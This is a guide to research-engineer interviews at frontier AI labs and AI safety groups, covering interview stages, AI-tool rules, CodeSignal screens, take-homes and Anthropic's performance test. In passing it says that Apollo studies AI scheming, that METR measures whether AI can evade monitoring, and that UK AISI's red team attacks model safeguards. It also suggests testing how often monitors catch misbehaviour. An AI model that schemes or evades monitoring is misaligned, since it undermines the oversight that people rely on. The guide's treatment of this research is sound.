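# Preparing for research-engineer interviews at frontier AI labs and AI safety organizations

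## What the interviews consist of at each employer

Research engineers in AI safety build and run the experiments, evaluations and software tools that research into the risks of advanced AI depends on. *Research Engineer*, an advertisement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco, describes a typical job. The engineer designs and runs experiments on large language models, builds tools for training and evaluating models at scale, and turns the results into publishable research. Much of the work is ordinary software engineering. Technical staff at Redwood Research, for example, have to run many AI agents in parallel, each in its own isolated software container, according to a reposted advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff*.

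Seven employers account for many of these jobs. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are frontier labs, which develop the most capable AI models and have their own safety teams. Redwood Research works on the risk that AI systems act against their developers' intentions. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims. METR measures what AI systems can do without human help and whether they can evade monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government research body.

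UK AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement with a deadline of 30 September 2026, separates research engineers from research scientists. Scientists choose the questions, design the experiments and are responsible for the conclusions. Engineers build the systems needed to run the experiments at scale and are responsible for their reliability, speed and reproducibility. Staff can alternate between the two roles. Other employers have merged them. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, describe jobs on Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team as "member of technical staff", with some people leaning towards engineering and others towards science. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities.) Anthropic used the same title for all its research and engineering hires in an older version of its careers page,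 *Join the team making AI safe*.

Candidates for the same job title may have different interviews. Anthropic said on that older page that its candidates fall into two groups, one strong in engineering and the other in research, and that it had tailored its interviews to each. On its current page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, it still advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they will perform better in the interviews.

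### The kinds of round

An interview loop is the full series of calls, tests and interviews that one employer uses for one role. Most loops for research engineers draw on the same few kinds of round:

- A timed coding screen is an early programming test with a fixed time limit. Candidates often take it alone on a platform such as CodeSignal, which can mark the code automatically.
- In a live coding interview, the candidate writes and runs code while an interviewer watches, asks questions and adds requirements.
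- A take-home is a task that the candidate does alone, usually within a stated number of hours. A work test is a task modelled on the job itself, at home or live.
- A work trial is one or more days of working with the team before the hiring decision.
- An ML-fundamentals round covers the mathematics, statistics and practice of machine learning (ML).
- In a research discussion, the candidate designs an experiment, defends a research direction or explains past work.
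- A motivation interview concerns the candidate's reasons for wanting the job and view of the employer's mission. Anthropic has a "culture interview" of this kind.

Two more types of interview come from general software hiring. In a system-design interview, the candidate plans a large piece of software, such as a chat service, without writing it. In a behavioural interview, the candidate describes how they acted in past jobs, for example during a disagreement, after a mistake, or when making a decision with poor information.

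Employers sometimes add new rounds. In October 2026, OpenAI began piloting a "mission interview" conducted by someone outside the hiring team (Forlini, *OpenAI is piloting a 'mission interview' for candidates*, 2026). The pilot started with marketing and human resources, so research-engineer candidates may not have this interview yet.

### The seven loops

Apollo Research (*Careers at Apollo*), METR (*Careers*), UK AISI (*Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*) and OpenAI (*Interview guide*) describe their interview stages on their own undated pages. Google DeepMind has an undated company-wide guide, and its safety team published a separate account in July 2026. Anthropic does not give the order of its stages, so the order below comes from two firms that sell interview preparation, Interviewing.io (*Anthropic's Interview Process & Questions*) and Hello Interview (*Anthropic Software Engineer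 Interview Guide*). Both describe the process for software engineers, and the one for research engineers may differ.

| Employer | Stages in order | Stated lengths | Total duration | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, software engineers (Interviewing.io, Hello Interview) | Recruiter call and timed coding screen, in either order; often a live coding screen or hiring-manager call; final interviews on coding, system design, past work and culture; references | Call 15–30 minutes; timed screen 60–90 minutes; final interviews 4–5 hours | 3–4 weeks | 2026 (Interviewing.io); undated (Hello Interview) |
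| Google DeepMind, company-wide | Initial interviews; skills interviews; final interviews; decision and offer | Not stated | 4–10 weeks, sometimes longer | Undated |
| Google DeepMind, AGI Safety and Alignment Team (Farquhar and Shah) | CV and written note; screening interview; about four remote interviews; team-matching interviews | Screening interview "short" | At least a couple of months | July 2026 |
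| OpenAI | Résumé review; introductory calls; one or more skills assessments; final interviews with 4–6 people | Final interviews 4–6 hours over 1–2 days | Not stated; about a week for each reply | Undated |
| Redwood Research | Not stated on its careers page | Not stated | Not stated | Undated |
| Apollo Research | CV and application questions; screening call; take-home; typically three role-specific interviews; leadership interview | 30 minutes; 2–2.5 hours; 60 minutes each; 60 minutes | Aims for a start within three months of application | Undated |
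| METR | Some or all of: code screen; take-home work tests; technical interviews; behavioural interviews; in-person work trial | Work trial about 2 days | Not stated | Undated |
| UK AISI, technical roles | CV and short statement; 1–2 skills assessments; 2–4 interviews, including one with leadership | Not stated | Not stated | Undated |

Only Apollo gives the length of every stage after the application. A candidate who completes them all spends about four and a half hours in calls and two to two and a half hours on the take-home. METR's process can take much longer, since its work trial alone takes about two days, but METR describes its list of stages as "a combination or subset", so a candidate may skip some of them.

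AISI's advertisement for its misuse red team, which attacks the safeguards of AI models to find their weaknesses, lists six possible stages: an initial assessment, a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview and a final interview with senior leaders. The institute's careers page is less specific and does not mention the research interview. AISI also requires a criminal record check and a baseline security clearance before it can appoint anyone, which may add time after the last interview.

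OpenAI gives the least detail about its interview format. Its skills assessment may be a pair-coding interview, a take-home or a technical test, depending on the team, and some roles require more than one. In engineering interviews, OpenAI looks for well-designed solutions, high-quality code, optimal performance and good test coverage. Parts of its interview guide may be out of date, since the recommended technical reading is a deep-learning textbook from 2016 and a reinforcement-learning course from 2018, neither of which covers today's language models.

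The table has a gap for Redwood because none of the sources here describes its interviews. On its careers page, Redwood asks for a deep interest in AI safety, communication and collaboration skills and, for technical roles, experience with machine learning and software engineering, but it doesn't explain the interview process. The reposted advertisement doesn't list any stages either. 80,000 Hours' *Redwood Research*, a listing by a careers-advice organization, includes openings for technical staff and an "empirical researcher" but no details of the process. Candidates have to ask Redwood directly, since older accounts by past applicants would be a poor substitute at an employer this small, where one new hiring manager can change the whole process.

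### Google DeepMind's two processes

Of the two accounts from Google DeepMind, the company-wide guide is more general and leaves out much of what the other includes. It covers every kind of role, from research to administration. It lists four stages and recommends the STAR method (situation, task, action, result) for structuring answers. Google DeepMind also promises in the guide to provide detailed, role-specific information at every stage.

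Farquhar and Shah describe how one safety team hires. Applicants send a CV and, ideally, a note with one paragraph on why they would be a good fit and one on why they want to work with the team. A person reads the note, and the team asks for blunt language and real reasons. The note matters most for applicants who have never worked on extreme risks from AI, because the team finds motivation especially hard to judge from a CV. The next step is a short screening interview, which the team designed so that long practice would not help much. A fairly small number of applicants go on to about four remote interviews, and a very small number reach team matching.

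The two accounts of timing are compatible, since "at least a couple months" is towards the upper end of the company's four to ten weeks. The company tells candidates not to use AI tools in live interviews or interview tasks "unless told otherwise", but the safety team makes an exception by allowing coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on instruction) in all its engineering interviews.

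A team's own published account of its interviews should take precedence over the company's general page and any outside guide. Design Gurus' *What Is the Google DeepMind Interview Process Like?*, from a company that sells interview courses, describes one or two phone screens with medium or hard LeetCode problems (short algorithm puzzles, named after a practice website), then five to seven further rounds, all without AI assistance. For the safety team, this description is wrong about the puzzles, the number of rounds and the use of AI, though it may be accurate for other parts of Google DeepMind.

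### Anthropic's loop, as candidates report it

Anthropic's interviews are the hardest to describe accurately because little of the large amount written about them comes from the company. Anthropic confirms that it interviews over Google Meet, that technical candidates write code in live tools such as CodeSignal and Colab (a browser-based notebook for running Python), and that it asks about experience and motivation. All information about the sequence and length of the interviews comes from other sources.

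Outside accounts agree that the process usually starts with a timed screen on CodeSignal, followed by a conversation or a live coding interview, and then a block of final interviews that mixes technical rounds with one on values. They disagree on the details. Interviewing.io puts the recruiter call first and says that candidates with a referral may skip the coding screen. Hello Interview warns that the screen can arrive before the call, and an anonymous candidate on Glassdoor reports an automated test before any contact with a human. Interviewing.io counts five final sessions of an hour each, while another Glassdoor reviewer had four of 55 minutes, three of them technical. Interviewing.io says the whole process takes three to four weeks, which may be optimistic, since some of Hello Interview's candidates waited several weeks after the interviews. Hello Interview also reports that a few candidates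 were rejected after the company had checked their references.

Some of this variation is probably real, because Anthropic's teams do not all interview in the same way. Rieseberg, a hiring manager at the company, wrote in *Hunger beats tenure* (27 October 2026) that he had stopped giving coding interviews that month. He speaks only for his own teams, but guides that describe two coding rounds as standard are already out of date for anyone applying to those teams.

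### How far to trust each kind of source

Employers' own pages are the most reliable evidence of what an employer intends, but they are brief and mostly undated, and nearly all the employers that describe a process say it varies by role or candidate. A job advertisement or a team's blog post is better, because it has a date and is about a particular job.

Google DeepMind asks every candidate to sign a non-disclosure agreement before the interviews, which it says lets it share information more freely. The agreement is also likely to discourage candidates from publishing what they saw, so first-hand accounts may be scarce, and detailed public accounts of its questions deserve some suspicion.

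Glassdoor reviews are anonymous, and reviewers often guess at what they could not see. The reviewer with the four final interviews concluded from one case that anything short of a perfect score on the coding screen brings an automatic rejection, but added "so it seems". Hello Interview has reports of candidates who advanced with imperfect scores and of others whom Anthropic rejected after perfect ones. People who have just received a form rejection may also be more likely to write a review than people who withdrew or moved on, which would bias the reviews as a whole.

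Preparation guides gather many such reports, but they are not fully independent of one another, and two guides may agree because they are based on the same reviews. The coaching firm IGotAnOffer built its guide to Anthropic's software-engineering interviews from 45 Glassdoor reports, Anthropic's careers page and its own earlier guides. Interviewing.io used a better source, current and former Anthropic engineers, but then checked the topics they mentioned against Glassdoor and its own practice interviews.

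The guides are also advertisements. Interviewing.io's account of Anthropic's interview process offers one-to-one coaching with "an Anthropic engineer" and tells readers that generic preparation will not be enough. It also advises candidates to conceal their salary expectations and links to its own negotiation advice. But *Scoop* (2026), from Axios, cites a source familiar with Anthropic's process who says the company does not negotiate offers.

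Anthropic applicants spend an average of $4,600 on private coaching, according to a Bloomberg television segment, whose reporter described a "cottage industry" of preparation firms. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, which summarizes a Bloomberg Businessweek article, gives the same average for "some applicants" and adds that current OpenAI and Anthropic employees run the coaching anonymously. Axios, also citing Bloomberg, quotes Interviewing.io founder Aline Lerner, who argues that a few thousand dollars is a sensible price for a salary $200,000 higher.

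That argument holds only if coaching changes the result, and there is no public evidence that it does. When the Bloomberg presenter asked whether coaching works, the reporter answered by describing what coaches sell, which is mock interviews and lists of likely questions. Much of what is on those lists is available for free, and a friend can run a mock interview.

### Questions to ask the recruiter

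The recruiter knows more than any guide and costs nothing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both promise to send preparation material, and Anthropic's older page told candidates who were unsure how much machine learning a role required to ask. The most useful questions are those whose answers change what a candidate practises:

- Which stages will this team use, in what order, and how long is each? At Google DeepMind in particular, does the team follow its own process or the company's?
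- Will the interviews treat the candidate as an engineer or as a researcher, and is there an ML-fundamentals round or a research discussion?
- What will the coding rounds look like? The platform, the language and the type of task all matter, and so does any special focus, such as programs that do several things at once.
- Which AI tools may the candidate use in each round, and does the answer differ between the take-home and the live interviews?
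- Is there a take-home or a work trial, how many hours or days does it take, and does the employer pay for it?
- If there is a system-design interview, does it concern products or infrastructure? Hello Interview recommends this question for Anthropic, where infrastructure teams go further into throughput, scheduling and recovery from failures.
- When do reference checks and team matching take place, and can the employer move faster if another offer has a deadline?

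At Anthropic, candidates may receive an automated coding screen before they have anyone to ask about it. They should check the invitation for the time limit, the number of parts and the rules on tools before starting the timed test.

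## Coding rounds, with and without AI tools

The three main forms of coding round for research engineers are staged practical problems, LeetCode-style problems, and live engineering with a coding agent. Each needs different practice. In a staged problem, the candidate builds a small system and extends it as new requirements arrive. When a coding agent writes most of the code, the interviewer judges how well the candidate plans, directs, and checks its work.

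### Anthropic's CodeSignal screen

Anthropic's timed coding screen has more public accounts than any other staged problem. Candidates from August 2023 to May 2026 describe the same format, one problem in four levels with 90 minutes in total. A research-engineer candidate who took it in April 2026 wrote that it was "not leetcode" and tested how quickly they could code to a specification and restructure their code as constraints were added (Glassdoor, *Research Engineer Interview*, 2023, which includes later reviews). An earlier candidate compared it to finishing a week's university programming project in 90 minutes (Glassdoor, *Software Engineer Interview*, 2023).

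The format matches a standard CodeSignal product, the Industry Coding Assessment, and one candidate for a researcher job identifies it by name in Glassdoor's *Anthropic Researcher Interview Questions*. CodeSignal's *Industry Coding Skills Evaluation Framework* (2021) sets out what each level contains and how long it typically takes:

| Level | New work | Typical minutes | Total lines of code by the end |
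|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3–4 simple methods | 10–15 | 15–20 |
| 2 | 1–2 methods that process data, such as a search | 20–30 | 30–45 |
| 3 | 3–5 methods that extend or wrap the earlier ones | 30–60 | 90–130 |
| 4 | 1–2 methods that extend the whole system | 30–60 | 110–160 |

The shortest times add up to exactly 90 minutes and the longest to 165, so only a candidate who is fast at every level will finish, and CodeSignal doesn't expect everyone to. More than half of the code is in level three, and CodeSignal warns that a poor early design makes levels three and four much harder. The framework excludes dynamic programming, binary search and other specialized algorithms, as well as concurrency (programs that do several things at once) and third-party libraries.

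The same document includes a sample task, a simplified file-hosting service, which is good free practice. In it, CodeSignal also tells candidates to read the whole question before they start. That may not be possible in Anthropic's test, because candidates told Hello Interview that they had to pass one stage's tests before the next stage unlocked, so they had to design for requirements they couldn't yet see.

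CodeSignal marks the code automatically. In the sample task, each test passed earns partial credit, so candidates should submit often. According to CodeSignal's *What are the Industry Coding Assessment (ICA) rules*, scores run from 200 to 600, and only people who submit nothing get 200. A separate CodeSignal help page says that candidates earn base points for how much of each module (a group of one or more questions) they solve, and bonus points only for modules they solve completely. CodeSignal doesn't explain how this applies to a single four-level problem. If each level counts as a module, finishing one level is worth more than half-finishing two.

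CodeSignal allows two attempts in 180 days, but the second requires a new invitation from the company. Anthropic asks rejected applicants to wait 12 months before applying again, unless their experience or skills have changed significantly. So candidates should take a practice test before opening the real one.

### Cut-offs and the reported six-part version

Anthropic has not published a passing score, and candidates' reports aren't enough to infer one. One research-engineer candidate scored 980 out of 1000 in May 2023 but was rejected without any further interview, and suspected a visa problem. That score can't be compared with current results because CodeSignal has since moved to a 200–600 scale, introduced as "Coding Score 2023".

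Other research-engineer candidates reported being rejected after reaching the third level (September 2024) and getting a "bad score" of about 50% (June 2024). A rejected candidate claims in Glassdoor's *Software Engineer Interview* (2024) that Anthropic turns down anyone who doesn't get through most of the fourth level. These reports suggest that reaching level three is often not enough, but they can't show how much of level four a candidate needs to complete.

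In 2026, a claim spread that Anthropic's CodeSignal test now has six stages. It comes from *Anthropic's CodeSignal Assessment in 2026* (deepsunai, 2026), a newsletter by Sundeep Teki, a paid interview coach. Teki cites three clients. Hello Interview also has reports of a six-part version, but still describes four levels as the standard product. A software-engineer candidate reported four stages in May 2026. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic uses more than one version.

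Teki's other claims have weaker support. He says the test was never about speed, but the candidates contradict him, and CodeSignal's datasheet, *Industry Coding Framework*, presents the 90-minute limit as a way to distinguish efficient engineers. He also cites Anthropic's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026) as evidence of how Anthropic designs its screens, but that article is about a take-home test for performance engineers. According to The Decoder, candidates could use AI on that test.

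### A worked example

In this invented example, the candidate builds a key-value store, a program that saves a value under a name (the key) and returns it on request. The time budget uses the low end of CodeSignal's ranges, minus five minutes for a final check.

| Level | Operations to add | Minutes | Clock at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set, get and delete a key | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | List all keys that start with a given prefix | 20 | 30 |
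| 3 | Versions of all four operations that take the current time; keys can expire | 30 | 60 |
| 4 | Back up the store and restore it later; each key keeps its remaining lifetime | 25 | 85 |
| Final check | Run all tests again and submit | 5 | 90 |

The quickest way through level one is to store each value directly:

```python
def set(self, key, value):
    self.data[key] = value

def get(self, key):
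    return self.data.get(key)
```

A slightly longer version stores a small record for each key and sends every lookup through one function:

```python
def set(self, key, value):
    self.data[key] = {"value": value}

def find(self, key):
    return self.data.get(key)

def get(self, key):
    record = self.find(key)
    return record["value"] if record else None
```

At level three, each key needs an expiry time. With records, the candidate adds one field and one condition (`ttl`, or "time to live", is the number of seconds before the key expires):

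```python
def set_at(self, key, value, now, ttl=float("inf")):
    self.data[key] = {"value": value, "expires": now + ttl}

def find(self, key, now=0):
    record = self.data.get(key)
    if record and now < record.get("expires", float("inf")):
        return record
```

The new versions of get, delete and prefix search all call `find` with the current time, and the old methods still work. If the dictionary holds bare values, there is nowhere to put the expiry time, so the candidate must either change what the dictionary holds and correct every method that reads it, or keep a second dictionary of expiry times and update both at every write and deletion. Either fix is feasible in a program this small, but both take time in the longest level, and one forgotten update can take ten minutes to find.

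Records help again at level four. The backup saves each live key with its value and remaining lifetime, and the restore adds that lifetime to the restore time to get the new expiry time. A common mistake is to save the dictionary itself instead of a copy, which means later writes also change the backup.

The better design needs three extra lines of code at level one. Teki advises candidates to spend the first 20 minutes on the data model. That seems too long, because it would use all the time for level one and half the time for level two. A couple of minutes is enough to ask what else each item might need to store, such as a time, an owner or a history.

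After finishing a practice problem, a candidate can ask a friend or an AI model to write another level, then implement it with a timer running. Hello Interview recommends doing the same with problems from LeetCode's "Design" category. Candidates should practice in a plain browser editor with AI autocomplete turned off.

Anthropic's live coding interviews also involve practical tasks, according to Hello Interview, but they last only 50 to 60 minutes. Reported examples include finding duplicate files, processing stack traces (the error reports from a crashed program) and transforming images according to written instructions. Infrastructure candidates report building a web crawler and then making it fetch several pages at once. CodeSignal's framework excludes concurrency, so preparing from it alone would not cover the second step.

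### Who still sets LeetCode-style problems

Parts of Google DeepMind use LeetCode-style problems. In Glassdoor's *Research Engineer Interview* (2022), which also has newer reviews, a London candidate described two coding interviews in December 2025 with problems at LeetCode's medium level. One problem was to evaluate a mathematical expression given as text. Another London candidate had two medium-to-hard problems with difficult follow-up questions in April 2026. Neither reviewer named the team. Farquhar and Shah say there is "no leetcode" in the screening interview for Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team.

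Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025), a job advertisement with a deadline of 31 October 2025, promises technical interviews close to the actual job and no "LeetCode-style general coding interviews". It suggests that candidates prepare by building evaluations of AI agents in Inspect, the software framework Apollo's evaluations team uses.

Accounts of OpenAI's coding questions conflict. Sale (2025), in *How to get (and ace) interviews at OpenAI!*, says that engineering candidates get medium or hard LeetCode questions. Interviewing.io's *OpenAI's Interview Process & Questions*, based on conversations with OpenAI engineers, describes the questions as "more practical than LeetCode". Both accounts come from firms that sell services to job candidates, and OpenAI's own guide does not resolve the disagreement.

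The two descriptions may overlap. A list that IGotAnOffer compiled from more than 100 Glassdoor reports about OpenAI includes an in-memory database and an LRU cache, which discards its least recently used item when full. The LRU cache is a well-known LeetCode problem, but an engineer might also build one at work. Interviewing.io's list of topics typical of OpenAI includes time-based data structures and versioned data stores, which are close to levels three and four of the example above.

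Sale says the general coding interview for research roles does not use LeetCode questions. The recruiter sends a list of topics in advance, but Sale still considers the round very hard to prepare for. A research-engineer candidate at OpenAI should therefore start with practical problems and add algorithm puzzles if the recruiter's description suggests they will come up.

LeetCode-style problems mainly test whether candidates can recognize a suitable method and explain how much time and memory it uses. The expression problem, for example, is much easier for someone who knows how to use a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. Candidates for Google DeepMind should practise medium problems aloud and prepare for follow-up questions, such as what changes if the input no longer fits in memory. Someone applying only to Apollo or taking only Anthropic's CodeSignal screen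 has little reason to study dynamic programming.

### Each employer's rules on AI tools

Anthropic relaxed its rules on applicants' use of AI in 2025 but kept its ban on AI in most assessments and in live interviews. In May, Fortune (2025) covered a ban on AI assistance in job applications. By July, as Burleigh reported in *$61.5 billion tech giant Anthropic has made a major hiring U-turn* (2025), the company was letting applicants refine their résumés and written answers with AI.

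Anthropic's current rules on applicants' use of AI are in *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025), last updated on 10 July 2025. Applicants should write a first draft themselves and may then improve it with Claude. They may also use Claude to prepare for interviews, but they may not use any AI in take-homes or live interviews unless Anthropic says otherwise. These rules were still in force on 30 October 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026).

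| Employer | Take-homes and other tasks | Live coding interviews | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No AI unless told otherwise | No AI unless told otherwise | July 2025; still in force October 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, company-wide | No AI unless told otherwise | No AI unless told otherwise | Undated |
| Google DeepMind, AGI Safety and Alignment Team | No take-home mentioned | Coding agents allowed without limit in all engineering interviews | July 2026 |
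| OpenAI | No rule in its interview guide; Interviewing.io reports a strict ban | Same | Both undated |
| Apollo Research | No rule in its advertisement | No rule in its advertisement | October 2025 |
| METR | No rule on its careers page | No rule on its careers page | Undated |

If an employer has not published a rule on AI tools, candidates should get one in writing before they start. This also applies to Redwood Research and UK AISI. Candidates should be especially careful with OpenAI, because a coaching firm's blanket statement may not hold for every team.

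Interviews that ban AI usually still let candidates look things up. Anthropic allows this for technical candidates, but advises them to know basic syntax and the standard libraries well enough that looking them up doesn't take up their time. Hello Interview says the ban also covers AI autocomplete. Search engines that put an AI-written answer above the results are a grey area, which candidates can avoid by going straight to the official documentation.

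### The case for each policy

Anthropic says its ban is meant to let it assess the candidate's own skills and see how they think through problems in real time. Some evidence suggests that working code no longer shows this. *Tips for Using AI Tools in Technical Interviews* (Jenney, 2026) describes interviews at an AI startup that allowed unlimited AI use, where about 20% of the candidates could not explain how their solutions worked. One had a correct program but didn't know what its first line did. Jenney's interviewers discovered the problem by asking, so his experience also supports allowing AI and questioning candidates about the result.

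The trading firm Jane Street also defends unaided coding in *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)*, published on 2 November 2026. Most of its engineers use language models every day, and since the summer it has been trying out some interviews that involve them. Most rounds will stay free of AI, because the firm is looking for good instincts about software and thinks it can judge these without AI. It also doesn't want to penalize candidates who have little experience with the tools.

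The argument for allowing agents is that an interview should resemble the job. Farquhar and Shah write that their team mostly cares how productive a person will be with strong coding agents, and they expect that most candidates who decline to use them will fail. Elicit, a company that builds AI tools for researchers, makes a similar case in *Engineering interviews in the era of agents*. All its engineers now spend most of their day directing agents, and a current model could solve most of its interview tasks from two years ago within minutes. It still bans AI in some early coding tasks that check basic fluency.

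Rieseberg, the Anthropic manager who dropped coding interviews for his own teams in October 2026, considers the old exercises a once "weak but useful" predictor that has stopped working, because his most effective colleagues succeed whether or not they are good at such tests. According to TechSpot, he has not chosen a replacement and for now looks for small prototypes in candidates' portfolios.

Rieseberg thinks coding without AI help no longer predicts good work and Jane Street thinks it still does, but neither gives figures. Rieseberg's teams build products, whereas a research engineer who can't read an experiment's code closely may publish a false result. That is a reason for safety teams to keep testing comprehension even when they allow agents. Many employers outside AI safety are becoming stricter about AI use. In an October 2026 survey of 1,500 employers by the job site ZipRecruiter,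 cited by TechSpot, about 70% had moved skills tests to supervised or in-person sessions to keep AI out.

### Practising with a coding agent

The key-value store is too easy for practice with AI tools because an agent can finish all four levels in minutes. A better exercise is larger and has an incomplete specification. For example, a candidate could spend an hour building a tool that puts 500 questions to a language model, marks the answers and resumes after a crash. The specification would omit how to handle the model's refusals to answer.

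Elicit describes a candidate who handled such a task well. They spent the first ten minutes reading the specification and working out an approach with an agent, and noted which requirements to do first and which to postpone. Before coding, they found a gap in the specification and wrote down their assumption about it. Meanwhile, other agents researched software libraries and looked for weaknesses in the plan. The candidate did not finish every requirement but could explain each decision.

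A candidate could reasonably divide the one-hour exercise into ten minutes to plan, five to write a few tests by hand, thirty-five to build the tool in small pieces and ten to try to break it. They should read each change before accepting it. One fault to look for is code that counts a failed request as a wrong answer, because the program would run without an error message but report too low a score for the model. When the candidate finds a fault, they should tell the agent exactly what is wrong, add a test for it and check that the correction hasn't broken anything else.

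Elicit and Jenney describe several common ways to fail:

- Some candidates give the agent the whole specification at once, without a plan. Elicit found planning rarer than it had expected.
- Others skim a long change and approve it when they can't possibly have read it, or let the agent run without asking permission for anything.
- Some can't explain the finished code. A good test in practice is to pick a line at random and say what would happen without it.

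Employers may judge a candidate's instructions to an AI agent as well as the code. CodeSignal now sells tests in which candidates build something with an agent and then explain their decisions. Interview Query's *CodeSignal's Agentic Assessments Signal a New Era for Technical Interviews* reports that employers receive a transcript of the conversation with the AI. Writing clear, specific instructions is therefore worth practising, even when vague ones would produce the same program.

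## Take-homes, work tests and work trials

Safety organizations rely heavily on samples of real work. METR evaluates candidates for its research jobs "primarily through work tests", according to its March 2026 advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. Apollo Research looks for a record of finished work that "speaks louder than credentials", and in its 2025 advertisement it welcomed self-taught candidates with no formal background or industry experience.

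One likely reason is that few applicants have held a similar job, so it is hard to judge from their CVs how well they would do it. Another is competition. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, writes in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* that safety organizations have many more good applicants than positions. They can therefore choose people who will contribute almost immediately, and a task taken from the job is a direct way to find them.

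### Preparing by doing the work

Hobbhahn applied to several safety organizations in 2022 and reached the final stages at some, but received no offers. He later ran 70 to 100 interviews for Apollo in less than a year. His main advice is to do the kind of work the job involves and publish it, instead of practicing LeetCode problems.

He compares two imaginary candidates for a job in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Both have a decent background in machine learning and good ideas for projects, but one has also spent three months on an interpretability project and published the code. The employer can judge that candidate's skills much more accurately, and the finished project is evidence of motivation and endurance.

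Hobbhahn bases this on his impressions as an interviewer and gives no figures on how well interview results predicted later work. The advice is still sound for employers whose tests resemble the job. Three months is too long for someone with an interview next month, but a project of one or two weekends is good practice for a take-home.

The employers say little about the content of their tests, so the projects in this table are suggestions based on the work they advertise:

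| Employer | What it says about its tasks | A suitable practice project |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Take-home work tests, then usually an in-person trial | Run an existing evaluation on a new model and explain what the score fails to measure |
| Apollo Research | A take-home "closely tied to real on-the-job tasks" | Build a small evaluation of an AI agent in Inspect |
| UK AISI | Technical interviews and take-home coding tests, adapted to the role | Test how often a monitor catches misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning |
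| Redwood Research | No test described in its advertisement | Run twenty agents in separate containers and collect their results reliably |

The AISI project comes from UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advertisement for its Model Transparency team with a deadline of 7 June 2026. The team planned to measure how easily people can monitor different models through their written reasoning. Candidates also had to be able to supervise AI agents and check the quality of their work, a skill worth practising in any of these projects.

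METR's trial now lasts about two days, but it used to be much longer. A general application form from January 2023, still online in 2026, describes one to three work tests followed, ideally, by a trial of one to four weeks (METR, 2026). METR pays for work tests and trials, subject to visa and other restrictions, and reimburses all travel and lodging.

METR doesn't say what candidates do during the trial. It advertises for people who work fast and reliably notice "important but subtle methodological limitations". In a trial, it would be sensible to produce a small working result on the first day, show it to someone, and spend the second day on its weaknesses.

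### Anthropic's performance-engineering test

The best-documented take-home in the field is for performance engineers, who make AI training and other large computations run faster. Tristan Hume, who designed it, describes its history in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, published by Anthropic in January 2026.

In November 2023, Anthropic was about to train Claude 3 Opus and had too few performance engineers for its new computing clusters. Hume asked for applicants on Twitter and got more promising candidates than the normal interviews could handle, so he spent two weeks designing a test. Candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic AI needs. They worked in their own editor, with nobody watching, and could use AI.

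Hume wanted the task to resemble the job, to be fun, and to require no specialist knowledge. He also wanted a wide spread of scores, so he avoided problems that depend on a single insight and made the task too deep for even strong candidates to finish. The first version contained a bug that candidates had to find before they could start, because debugging is part of the work.

More than 1,000 candidates have completed the test, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic. One applicant from the Twitter group scored far above everyone else and, soon after he was hired, found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, and Anthropic hired them confidently because of their scores.

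Anthropic's own models then made the test useless twice. By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by handing the task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all human results within the four-hour limit. Hume used Opus 4 to find where it began to do poorly, and started the second version of the test there. He also cut the time limit to two hours, because finding a free four-hour block was delaying applications by weeks.

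The second version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour, then stopped because it concluded, as most people do, that memory speed made further progress impossible. When Hume told it what score was achievable, it found a way around the limit. After two hours, it had matched the best human result in that time, which came from someone who had relied heavily on Claude.

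Some colleagues suggested banning AI, but Hume wanted candidates to be able to distinguish themselves with the tools they would use at work. Others suggested requiring candidates to do much better than Claude alone. He feared this would reward sitting back and watching Claude, since candidates typically spend half of the two hours understanding the problem.

His first replacement was based on a difficult optimization from his own work, but Opus 4.5 solved it when given more time to think. The test he adopted is deliberately strange. Candidates solve puzzles inspired by the programming games of the studio Zachtronics, writing the shortest program they can with a tiny set of instructions. He provides no debugging tools, so candidates must decide whether to spend time building their own. An applicant for this job could prepare by playing *Shenzhen I/O*, the game Hume names, and by practising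 writing a quick debugger for an unfamiliar machine.

Early scores on the puzzles matched the quality of candidates' past work well, according to Hume. Anthropic's article still described the third version as "Claude-resistant" in September 2026, but it includes no results for models newer than Opus 4.5. Newer models do far better on the original test, so they may have beaten the puzzles too.

### The released version, step by step

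Anthropic has released the original problem for anyone to try. It measures speed in clock cycles, the basic time steps of the simulated chip, and the starting program takes 147,734. The test's documentation on Mintlify also lists this number as the baseline in the code.

The program sends 256 numbers through a tree with 2,047 nodes, each of which holds a number. In every round, the program combines each travelling number with the number at its current node and scrambles the result with a fixed formula called a hash. The travelling number then goes left if the result is even and right if it is odd, and returns to the top after the bottom level. Over 16 rounds there are 4,096 steps, and the starting program needs about 36 cycles for each.

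It is slow because it does only one operation per cycle. According to trirpi, an engineer who works on AI kernels (the small programs that run on accelerators), the chip can do all of the following in a single cycle:

- 12 arithmetic operations on single numbers
- 6 vector operations, each of which does the same arithmetic on 8 numbers
- 2 loads from main memory and 2 stores to it
- 1 control operation, such as choosing between two values

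The first improvement is to pack several operations into one cycle:

```python
# One operation per cycle: 3 cycles
{"alu": [add]}
{"alu": [multiply]}
{"load": [read_next]}

# Packed: 1 cycle
{"alu": [add, multiply], "load": [read_next]}
```

This works only if the operations don't depend on each other's results. The steps for a single number depend on each other, because the program can't choose a branch until it has finished the hash. But the 256 numbers are independent, so the chip can hash some while it loads data for others.

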